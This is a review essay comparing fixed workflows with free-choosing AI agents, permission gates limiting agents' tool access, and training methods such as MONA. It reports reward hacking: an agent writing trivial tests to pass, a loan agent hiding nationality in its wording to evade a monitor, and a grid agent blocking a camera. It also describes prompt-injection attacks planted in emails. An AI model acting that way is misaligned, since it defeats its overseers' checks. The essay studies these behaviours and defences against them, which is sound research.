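In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025, on 19 benchmarks of financial, medical, planning and reasoning questions. For each benchmark, a researcher wrote a set of tools and a fixed workflow that called them. Some tools were ordinary program functions, and others were "pseudo-tools", which pass one part of the problem to a separate model call that receives only that part. A free agent had the same tools but chose its next call after each result. As a baseline, the model also answered every question in a single call without tools.

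The workflows got 64% of the answers right on average, the agent 56% and the single call 47%. Per 100 questions, the workflows cost $0.70, the agent $1.66 and the single call $0.44. That comes to about 1.1 cents per correct answer for the workflows and 3.0 cents for the agent, with the single call cheapest at 0.9 cents. The capability penalty for fixing the steps was therefore minus eight points. Eight of the 19 benchmarks give an idea of the spread:

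| Task | Workflow | Agent | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations from financial reports (FinQA) | 75% | 32% | 62% |
| US income tax from completed forms | 50% | 15% | 11% |
| Tracking objects as people move them | 58% | 36% | 35% |
| Queries and orders in patient records (MedAgentBench) | 87% | 69% | 0% |
| Retail customer service | 52% | 56% | 11% |
| Word problems that need a table | 90% | 97% | 87% |
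| Working out a date from a description (Date Understanding) | 84% | 93% | 52% |
| Questions about a small table of penguins | 63% | 72% | 93% |

The workflows scored higher on 12 benchmarks and the agent on 7. The agent never led by more than nine points, while the workflows led by 43 on FinQA and 35 on income tax. Those two benchmarks account for just over half of the total difference, and without them the workflows' average lead falls to about four points. Some of the other results are effectively ties. For example, the workflow's two-point lead on the rules for basketball contracts comes from a single test case out of 46.

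On FinQA the agent scored 30 points lower than the same model answering in one call. The agent could also have answered directly, so its use of tools must have caused the drop. Kumar and colleagues report that its tool calls often failed because of errors in form or content. The workflow scored 43 points higher than the agent on this benchmark, but only 13 points higher than the model answering in one call.

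The workflows also got more human attention. Over about six weeks, each of the nine researchers built and tuned systems for one to three benchmarks, trying out tools and prompts on practice questions. The agent was given the same tools but ran on a default prompt. Kumar and colleagues accept that tuning the agent by hand would reduce its errors, but they found this slow and expensive, and a few badly planned trials cost hundreds of dollars. Their comparison fairly shows what a small team gets for its effort, but it probably understates how well an agent could do if it were tuned as carefully as the workflows.

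The workflows saved about one cent in computing costs per question. If designing one cost $5,000 in salaries, the savings would cover that only after half a million questions, or sooner if the extra correct answers also had value.

People may not have to do this work for much longer. In further runs on three reasoning tasks, Kumar and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write and revise workflows from the hand-made tools. These averaged 73%, against 62% for the hand-built workflows, at about the same running cost. On the same tasks, an agent with hand-made tools averaged 43%, and one whose tools a model had extracted from records of earlier runs averaged 71%. So better tools were enough to put the agent ahead of the hand-built workflow, though at almost ten times the cost. (On some other benchmarks, the automatically written workflows stopped calling a language model at all and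 solved the questions by text matching and search. Kumar and colleagues call this "reward hacking", although most of these programs also worked on new questions.)

### Agents repairing broken analyses

Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, took five studies whose R code reproduced the published results and inserted errors to make 130 broken versions. Category A had wrong file paths, missing packages and typos. Category B added problems such as missing variables and outdated packages, and category C lacked whole functions or blocks of code. A repair counted only if the code ran and its output matched the original.

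In the fixed procedure, a program ran the script, sent the script and error log to the model, and ran the corrected script it returned, for at most five rounds. The fullest version of the prompt also contained the published paper, the supporting scripts and detailed instructions. The agents used the same model, Qwen3-Coder, in one of two ready-made harnesses, OpenCode or Claude Code. They could open files, edit them and rerun the analysis as they chose for up to 20 minutes.

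| Share repaired with Qwen3-Coder | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure, fullest prompt | 52.9% | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| Agent in OpenCode | 81.5% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Agent in Claude Code | 96.3% | 91.7% | 82.1% |

In relative terms, the fixed procedure's success rate was between a fifth and almost half lower than the agents'. Shah and colleagues' figures show that the agents' lead in both harnesses was largest on the simplest errors and smallest on the hardest, which contradicts their statement that the gains were particularly strong on complex failures. A likely reason for this pattern is that an agent can list a folder and see where the data file is, while the model in the fixed procedure has to infer this from an error message. Adding a list of files to every prompt might therefore close much of the gap in category A without letting the model choose any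 steps.

The size of the penalty also depends on factors other than how much freedom the model has. The two harnesses differ by 13 to 15 points with the same model. On the hardest errors, a better model helped about as much as an agent harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro in the fixed loop repaired 73.5% of them, more than Qwen3-Coder did as an agent in OpenCode. The budgets also differed. The fixed loop had five rounds of prompting, which may use far less computing than the agents' 20 minutes of free work.

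Shah and colleagues call the study work in progress and plan to add more studies, models and kinds of failure. They also acknowledge a weakness in the set-up, which is that nothing prevented the agents from looking at the correct outputs stored in the same container. The researchers read the logs and found that no agent had done so before finishing its repair.

### Known steps and steps that must be found

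The most obvious explanation for the different results is that income tax follows the same calculation for every taxpayer, so someone can write down the steps once, while each step in repairing a script depends on the result of the previous one. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends workflows when the structure of a task is known, and agents only when the task "genuinely requires dynamic routing or open-ended exploration".

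Customs classification is a clear example of a task whose steps are known in advance. Every traded product needs a code from the tariff, which is a tree of chapters, headings and subheadings with notes on which rule takes priority. A thin filament of the plastic PLA, for example, belongs under plastic filaments rather than under its polymer, because the notes put form before material. A model asked for the code in a single step tends to get the material right but miss the priority rule. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, built a six-stage workflow that goes down the tree and loads the relevant notes before each decision. It found the right six-digit code for 64% of 632 products. A much smaller model in the same workflow chose the same code as the larger one in 77% of cases, so much of the performance comes from the procedure.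 Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same model as an agent that plans its own steps, so their results illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

Kumar and colleagues' benchmarks test whether workflows win when the steps are known in advance, and on several they don't. The steps for reading a small table about penguins are as predictable as those for a tax form, yet the agent beat the workflow, and a single call beat both by more than 20 points. The agent also beat the workflow on dates and on word problems with tables. The model could already do all these tasks. With a carefully written prompt, a single call reached 98% on the penguins, 88% on the dates and 96% on the word problems, above the workflow each time. Splitting a problem that the model can solve whole gains nothing and can lose information between the parts, as Ngo objected to Drexler's services. For a workflow to win, the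 steps must be known and the model must also be bad at finding or following them unaided.

MedAgentBench is an exception in the opposite direction. The system has to query a database of patient records, which seems to require exploration, but the workflow scored 18 points higher than the agent. The requests are of a few recurring kinds, such as looking up vital signs or ordering a laboratory test, and whoever built the workflow presumably worked out which queries each kind needs during the six weeks of design. Whether a task's steps are "known" therefore depends on how much experience someone has had with it, and can change.

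Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system at Microsoft's Azure networking division that turns an agent's repeated work into fixed procedures. An agent investigates each new kind of network incident, and people must approve any changes it proposes. After at least ten successful runs, nine tenths of them with the same sequence of actions, the system turns that sequence into a fixed workflow with a few model calls. After 50 more successes and a human review, it replaces the remaining model calls with ordinary code. Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model at all rose from zero to about 45%. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70%, while the number of incidents doubled.

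The system can also move incidents from a fixed program back to a workflow that uses a model. It did this when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and caused one of the programs to fail, and it kept those incidents there until the new format had caused no trouble for a while. These figures come from one company, without a control group, and Malik expects smaller savings where most incidents are new.

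### From Agentless to simpler harnesses

*Agentless* (2024) tested a fixed procedure for repairing software bugs. The procedure had three phases: locating the faulty code, writing a repair and checking it. The model did not plan its own steps or use tools by itself. The location of the bug was not known in advance and varied from case to case, but the order of work stayed the same. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports, the procedure scored higher than all other open-source systems, including agents, at low cost.

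The pipeline remained in use for training models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified version that only picks out the relevant files, so that the model can focus its reasoning on the repair and training can reward that skill alone.

Most coding systems became agents, and then the agents' harnesses began to shrink. The usual example is mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that it scores about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked bug reports. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent's scores with those that model developers got using their own, fuller harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored 11 points higher with the fuller harness. The difference was 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 points for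 Gemini 3 Pro.

Developers supplied the higher scores, and gaps tend to narrow as a benchmark gets easier, so these figures may exaggerate the trend. But more controlled studies also show it for bug fixing. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, OpenCode's lead fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to less than 3 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the lead was largest in the middle of the range and under one point with the newest. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports on three open models in three harnesses. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for harnesses. The harness had more effect on token use. One of the models, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent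 as in another harness.

Hu and colleagues got different results on larger jobs. They used ProgramBench, where the system has to rebuild a whole program from scratch while running the original to see how it behaves. Only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode, by 7 to 9 points. In one task, an agent in the plain harness ran the original program 133 times and passed a quarter of the tests, while an agent with better tools and specialised helpers ran it 43 times and passed two thirds. Weaker models couldn't make use of the additional tools and helpers. Automatically summarising the agent's earlier work to save tokens lowered even the strong models' scores by 4 to 5 points.

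In several other comparisons from 2026, the results varied with the job. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, found almost no difference on average between two AI companies' own harnesses and a neutral one. With Claude Opus 4.8, though, the company's harness was 9 points worse than the neutral one on work in large code repositories and 24 points better on programming contests. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a minimal harness beat Claude Code and another elaborate harness on scientific research tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, while a weaker model scored between 56% and 58% in all of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, used little more than a bare agent loop and matched or beat specialised systems for long-term memory and self-improvement, at 20 to 70% of their cost.

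All of this evidence about bounded tasks is indirect, because each comparison is between agents that choose their own steps. It indicates that developers now have to supply less structure for routine programming. These studies don't show whether a modern version of Agentless would lose to an agent with the same frontier model.

### Workflows with frontier models

The most direct test of model strength comes from robot navigation. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, gave models written directions to follow through simulated buildings. The free agent got a single camera view and four commands (forward, left, right and stop), and decided for itself when to look and when to move. The researchers then put the same models into two existing workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, in which a program decides when to consult the model and what to do with its answer. Both workflows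 also include a trained module that suggests waypoints, meaning places to go next. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the free agent SmartWay's waypoint module in place of the basic movements. The table combines these results, as the share of 100 routes completed:

| Model | Agent, basic movements | SmartWay | O2C-Nav | Agent, waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 49% | 54% | 67% |
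| GPT-5.6 | 57% | 45% | 58% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 65% | 69% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 62% | 62% | 81% |

The first three columns show that both workflows beat the agent with GPT-5.5 but lose to it by 13 to 21 points with the two Claude models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger models do better when they direct the work themselves. On this evidence, the advantage of a workflow turns into a substantial penalty as models get stronger.

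When given the same kind of waypoints as the workflows (last column), however, the agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 67% of the routes, 13 to 18 points more than the workflows. For Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the lead was 15 to 19 points. So the workflows' early advantage probably came from the waypoint module and not from the fixed order of steps. When both sides have waypoints, fixing the order lowers the completion rate by about as much with a weaker model as with a strong one. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the systems also differ in how they handle earlier images, so gaps of a few points mean little. SmartWay, which dates from 2025, also can't have been tuned for models that came out a year later.

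The value of restricting a model to waypoints depended on how strong the model was. The restriction raised success from 5% to 43% for Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, but changed it by at most two points for the four strongest Claude models tested. Opus 5.5 did slightly better still, at 86%, when it could choose between waypoints and basic movements. The weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the choice (51%) than with waypoints alone (59%). Choosing well between two ways of moving is a separate skill, and a model that lacks it does better with only one.

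### Workflows that models write

A model can also write the whole procedure itself and then follow it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-V3.1 write a complete program of tool calls for each question before running any of it. The programs scored 49% on average, 7 points below the agent that replanned after each result and 15 points below the hand-built workflows. The model couldn't see intermediate results while planning, and it lacked the workflow designers' experience. It did well on questions suited to programming, such as object tracking, where it scored 67%, higher than either the workflow or the agent.

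Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual benchmarks are too easy for workflows to help. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, they examined 121 datasets that developers of workflow generators had used to test their methods. In 85 of them, the task was to solve a single mathematics problem, give a short factual answer or write one small function, which a competent agent can do in one pass.

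Guo and colleagues then compared model-generated workflows of several cooperating agents with a single agent. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, with equal computing budgets. On questions about long documents, the workflows scored 40.5% and the single agent 48.0%. On questions about financial filings, the scores were 33.0% and 38.0%. The researchers next used rules to make the long-document tasks harder, for example by bundling several questions about different documents into one task or hiding the right document among decoys. On these harder tasks, the workflows scored 51.6% and the single agent 12.3%.

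This reversal occurred because there was now more evidence than the model could usefully read at once, so it had to be divided up, which the workflow did. Guo and colleagues present the result as proof that such reversals exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. The two versions of the test must also differ in more than difficulty, because the workflow scored 11 points higher on the supposedly harder one.

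In the main experiments, all on hardened tasks, the larger model gained more from a workflow. Before any special training, the gain was 11 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 17 points for the 9-billion-parameter version. Both models are tiny by current standards. A frontier model can read far more at once, so the bundles would probably have to be much larger before a single agent failed in the same way.

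## Experiments that limit what an agent may read, change or use

A developer can let an agent choose its own steps and still restrict the files, accounts and programs it uses. Zhou and colleagues set a limit of this kind when they restricted some robot agents to waypoints. In office software, developers usually limit access for security. An agent that reads email will eventually open a message containing instructions from a stranger. If it follows them, the damage depends on what else it can access.

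### Least privilege for agents

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its current task needs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule to agents. Companies usually apply it to employees by role. An accountant gets every permission that accountants ever need, since nobody has time to reset permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that finer control is practical for agents because their tasks arrive as text that a program can read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes deciding access at every tool call.

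A developer can restrict an agent's access by having the harness hide some tools from the model. A program between the model and its tools, here called a gate, can also check each call and refuse those that break a rule. The rule can cover a call's arguments, which are the details the model fills in. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that may send Slack messages only to its own user.

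Rules can even specify where a tool call's argument comes from. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named code repository. The agent may fill spreadsheet cells with text from the PDFs, but it may not take the repository's name from them.

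Permissions can also be limited in time. *CreepScope* (2026) points out that if an agent holds every permission for the whole task, each one remains available before its first use and after its last. A stricter system grants a permission for one call and lets it expire within seconds.

Hiding tools can improve performance even when nobody is attacking. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), raising the number of visible tools from 8 to 128 cut the success rate by 12 points. In *ToolMenuBench* (2026), models completed 32% of tasks when they saw about 125 tools at each step, and 86% when a filter showed them only about one. Much of that gain probably comes from help with planning, because a filter that shows only one tool has in effect chosen the next step. Cruder filters can lower performance. In *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), the success rate was 61% when a keyword search picked five tools and 72%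 when it picked ten, both lower than when the model saw every tool.

### How benchmarks score usefulness

Most experiments on access limits use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack team. When the agent stops, a program inspects the simulated accounts to check, for example, whether money has moved.

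*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three scores that researchers usually report. Ordinary usefulness is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes. Usefulness under attack is the same share when an outsider has planted malicious instructions in something the agent reads. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim. Security alone is a poor guide, because an agent that refuses every call is perfectly secure but can't do its tasks. The capability penalty is the drop in ordinary usefulness when the agent is restricted.

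### Small losses with hand-written rules

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) ran the same models on the same tasks with and without their gate. On AgentDojo, the gate reduced ordinary usefulness by 3.1 points with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and by 7.2 points with the newer GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of simpler, mostly one-step tasks, the losses were 3.9 points with GPT-4o and 2.0 points with GPT-5.4.

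These percentages correspond to very few tasks. On AgentDojo, 3.1 points is three tasks out of 97 and 7.2 points is seven. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built 51 ordinary tasks for InjecAgent, so the losses there are two tasks and one. They ran each condition once, and agents often give different results when they repeat a task. The figures are evidence of a loss of a few points, but they don't show that the newer model loses more.

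In return, the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo fell from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o and from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4. When attacks were present, the restrictions barely changed usefulness, which rose by about one point with GPT-4o and fell by less than one with GPT-5.4. This is presumably because attacks also distract an unrestricted agent from its work. An organisation whose agents read a lot of text from strangers may therefore lose less usefulness than the scores without attacks suggest.

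Progent, the older system, completed 68% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, while AgentCap completed 78% and the unrestricted agent about 81%. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute Progent's lower score to overly narrow rules. A language model writes the rules for each task and often permits only the argument values it predicts, so Progent blocks legitimate calls with other values. But Shi and colleagues, who built Progent, found little or no loss of usefulness in their own AgentDojo tests. Each team got good results for its own system, so the ten-point gap may partly reflect how well each team knew its own software.

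AgentCap's developers wrote its rules by hand for each of the four settings after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks. They froze the rules before the test, but they had the advantage of knowing what kinds of work the agent would have to do. A company writing rules for its own staff would have to guess some of this.

### One refused call

One of AgentDojo's tasks is to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". Suppose AgentCap's published rule for payments applies. The agent must first check the account balance, state an approved purpose, and take the recipient from a trusted source. Permission then covers one payment within 30 seconds. A legitimate payment could go as follows:

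1. The agent opens the file, reads the amount and the account to pay, and checks the user's balance.
2. It proposes a payment to that account and gives "pay a bill" as the purpose.
3. The gate checks the recipient before the call reaches the bank. The account number appears only in the text of the file. If the author of the rules marked such text as untrusted, the gate refuses the call, because anyone could have written the number there.
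4. The gate records the refusal and returns the reason to the agent. No money has moved, and the agent can continue.
5. The agent looks for the number in a source that the rules do trust, such as the user's own request or perhaps a list of saved payees. If it finds the number there, it proposes the payment again with the trusted value. Otherwise, it has to ask the user or leave the bill unpaid.

A wrong refusal adds only a few steps if the agent has a second route, but otherwise the whole task fails. AgentCap's default settings could make a wrong refusal a serious setback even when a second route exists. Each refusal cuts an agent's trust score by 30%, so the first lowers it from the initial 0.8 to 0.56, while the published payment rule requires at least 0.8. The score recovers by 1% of its distance from 1 after each normal call, so the agent would need about 80 normal calls before it could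 pay anything. The second attempt in step 5 would therefore fail too, and a person would have to pay the bill. Lowering trust after a refusal makes sense if refusals usually indicate an attack, but it increases the harm from each mistaken refusal.

### Working out what a task needs

The same action can be necessary for one task and excessive for another. Wu and colleagues studied this in "skills", downloadable bundles of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. One example skill analyses a code repository, collects details of the user's computer and sends a report to an outside address. All three actions are legitimate if the user asked for a report with those details to be sent to that address. If the user wanted only a summary on the screen, the last two are excessive. Of the 68,312 public skills that Wu and colleagues examined, 6,590 did more than at least one plausible task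 required.

When the excessive actions were removed or disabled, agents completed 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (58%), a loss of 42 percentage points. Agents completed all 249 when each action was kept but allowed only for tasks that called for it, although 13 of the outputs were no longer equivalent to the originals.

Deletion is easy to beat because it breaks any task that needs the deleted function. The perfect score may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of requests, because SkillScope derives its conditions from computer-generated tasks and the 249 test tasks seem to come from the same set. The conditions also consist partly of written instructions that the agent's model has to interpret, and 54 of 472 excessive uses still occurred.

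Noyan tested the harder problem of predicting permissions from a new task description, using an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. On 100 tasks, a small model trained for the purpose withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% and granted an unnecessary one on 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model, withheld a necessary permission from 11% but granted an unnecessary one on 42%. Noyan had decided before the experiment that a usable system should withhold necessary access from fewer than 10% of tasks, and no setting of either model achieved this.

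The gain in security was still large. Noyan weighted the 15 permissions by risk and compared each method with granting all of them. Granting permissions by role removed 28% of the risk-weighted total, while a system that also used the small model's task-by-task predictions removed 84%. No agent carried out any of the tasks, so the 21% is a rate of faulty permissions, not a measured loss of capability. Some of the tasks with faulty permissions would have failed anyway, and in others a user could have supplied the missing permission.

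Noyan also tested fixed prohibitions on risky pairs of permissions. For example, one rule stopped an agent that could read uploaded files from also making web requests. When these rules applied to every permission a role granted, they blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data analysis. Yet 56 of the 57 blocked tasks never needed both permissions in the pair. Blocking an agent only when it tried to use the second permission should have let almost all of these tasks through, though Noyan did not test this.

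### The labour of writing rules

Enforcing these limits adds almost no computing time. Each of AgentCap's checks takes less than a fifth of a millisecond. Deciding what the rules should be takes more work. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers supplied the permitted actions and resources for every task, which is feasible in an experiment but laborious in an office where new tasks come up all day.

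Rules can also conflict, so the permissions have to be checked in pairs. AgentCap's customer-service policy covers eight permissions, which make 28 pairs; 33 permissions would make 528. A program that checked the policy found that no agent could delete a customer record, because the rule on what had to come first contradicted the rule on which permissions an agent could hold together. If a company reuses one set of rules for thousands of similar tasks, the labour per task is small, as it is with a fixed workflow, but for one-off work, writing the rules could take longer than doing the task.

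Language models can take over some of this work. SkillScope used about 47,000 tokens per skill, an expense that recurs only when the skill changes. Progent's model writes rules at the start of a task and revises them as the agent learns more. Revisions that narrow access take effect automatically, while those that widen it can require a person's approval. Only 6% of revisions on AgentDojo widened access. But *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that even frontier models withhold permissions a task needs and grant others it doesn't, so automation saves labour partly at the expense of more wrong refusals. (Developers can also train the agent itself to choose narrower tools, as Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, did.)

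### Newer coding agents

*Permission Denied* (2026) tested six recent models as coding agents. They worked with normal access, then without administrator rights, and then under strict restrictions based on standards from NIST, the US standards agency. The table compares normal access with the strict restrictions, and its last column shows the rise in model cost per successful task.

| Model | Normal access | Strict restrictions | Penalty | Rise in cost per success |
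|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 79.3% | 3.2 points | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.2% | 67.5% | 9.7 points | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5% | 57.3% | 12.2 points | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.6% | 73.6% | 4.0 points | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.8% | 68.7% | 4.1 points | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 58.9% | 13.5 points | 47% |

Fable 5 and Terra did equally well with normal access, but Terra lost more than twice as many points under the restrictions. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also did equally well with normal access, but Sonnet 5 lost three times as many points as Opus 4.8 under the restrictions. Working within restrictions therefore seems to be a partly separate skill, one that the more expensive models in each company's range are better at. The margins of error are mostly between one and four points, so the losses of three or four points are uncertain, while those of ten or more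 are much more reliable.

Success rates also understate the effect of the restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell by only three points, but each success cost 29% more, probably because the agent spent extra steps on blocked actions and alternatives. On tasks that were still possible, runs with no blocked action succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 47% for runs with at least one. Blocking doesn't account for all of that gap, because an agent that is already struggling tries more actions and so runs into more restrictions.

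### Needs that emerge on the way

In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. At first the agent needs only to find the email, but when it opens the list, it finds that it must also read the user's recent messages and post a summary on Slack. A gate that fixed permissions beforehand would have to either grant access that nobody knew was necessary or refuse the rest of the job.

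AgentDojo contains a few tasks like this, such as reading a file and following the instructions in it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) suggests that an agent read such a file first and request permissions once it knows the real task. This works when a single document contains all the instructions, but less well when each step reveals the next.

According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. They therefore built 60 tasks that all do, in online shopping, software projects and daily life. An average task takes about seven steps across three applications, compared with three or four steps in one or two applications for AgentDojo. The table shows ordinary usefulness, with no attack, for three models from 2024 and 2025:

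| Limit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 52% | 60% |
| DRIFT: rules from an initial plan, with later exceptions | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Progent: rules that change during the task | 7% | 25% | 13% |
| Tool Filter: tools chosen at the start | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| CaMeL: a fixed program written from the request | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-4o, Progent lost about a sixth of the unrestricted agent's successes in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentDojo test, but seven eighths here. Li and colleagues explain that permissions were hard to set accurately for so many tools, and that Progent's errors accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful. Tool Filter removed tools that looked irrelevant at the start but turned out to be essential. CaMeL's zeros are partly due to fixing the steps in advance, since its program can't change when the plan has to.

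These results probably exaggerate the loss in everyday use. Li and colleagues designed the benchmark to expose this weakness, so it has no simple tasks to raise the average. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed one obvious way to recover from a refusal. The comparison did not include AgentCap, so we don't know whether its rules would have done better.

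The tasks that Li and colleagues call open-ended are short, and they are still bounded because a person sets the goal and the end point. Only the steps are unknown at the start. An agent asked to find out why sales in Spain have fallen might need last year's prices, a supplier's emails or the records of a closed shop, and nobody could list these beforehand. None of these benchmarks includes work of that kind. Limiting the agent's access would probably reduce its performance on such work by much more than the few points that AgentCap lost on AgentDojo, unless someone widens that access as the agent's needs become clear.

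## Systems whose limits come from training

Gates and fixed workflows restrict a model from outside, so it can do more as soon as someone removes them. Developers can also build a limit into the model through training, without having to write rules for each task. But researchers can't read a trained limit as they would a list of permissions, so they have to test what the model has lost and how reliably the limit holds.

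### Short planning horizons

Reinforcement learning normally rewards each action for everything that follows from it. An agent can therefore learn to prepare, several steps ahead, a result that scores well but that nobody wanted, which is a form of reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind that removes the incentive to do this. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At step i of a task with T steps, the two methods train the agent to maximise different sums:

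ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ

Here r is the reward that a step earns directly, and a is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards don't affect what a MONA agent learns to do now, so it gains nothing by setting up a trick. It can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. The overseer may be a person, another model or even a prediction market, but must not judge an action by its actual results. (Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI has a similar rule.)

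In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded it for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and for code that passed those tests. With ordinary training, the agent learned to make its own tests trivial. When asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. This agent earned more training reward than the MONA agent but scored lower on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The two agents had the same rewards and differed only in their horizon.

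In the second test, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

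The capability penalty depends on the score used. MONA's training reward was up to 0.6 lower per loan decision, but judged by what the designers wanted, it lost nothing in the loan task and did better in the programming task.

The third test was a simulated 4×4 grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but can instead block a camera and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from DeepMind's released data. With ordinary training, the agent used this trick in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it behaved as intended in 99.9%. However, the overseer had perfect foresight, because the researchers had calculated its judgements from an ideal solution.

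Heath replaced this overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to tell intended moves from cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low success rate may reflect the short training more than the imperfect overseer. The lack of cheating may also reflect the short training, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat.

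Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses no capability when approval is ideal. If the approval instead reflects how well some expert would do from each position onwards, the agent does at least as well as that expert. The loss therefore comes from good plans that the overseer can't recognise. AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and training with MONA would be unlikely to produce a move like that. In the loan task, letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and basing approval on its result brought back the hidden use of nationality. Overseers must therefore judge a plan without knowing whether it worked, which is often the easiest evidence to use.

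The argument about incentives applies to models of any size, but the measured losses are harder to generalize. The language-model tests had only two steps, and nobody has measured how much capability an agent that works for hours would lose under MONA. Developers can compromise by letting the agent learn from the next few outcomes as well. On the grid, this tended to improve performance but also made cheating more common. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that simply returns the answers its tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough.

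### Making a general model narrow

A model trained only on one field, so that it is excellent there and incapable elsewhere, may not learn that field well. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows this with an artificial puzzle, in which a network sees a string of zeros and ones and must say whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions is odd or even. None of the 40 networks trained only on this puzzle learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included four easier puzzles, each covering four of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one.

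The likely reason is that a network can combine the answers to the four easy puzzles, while finding all 16 positions at once is extremely difficult. If real skills build on one another in this way, a model might need broad training before it could learn tax law well. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad range of text.

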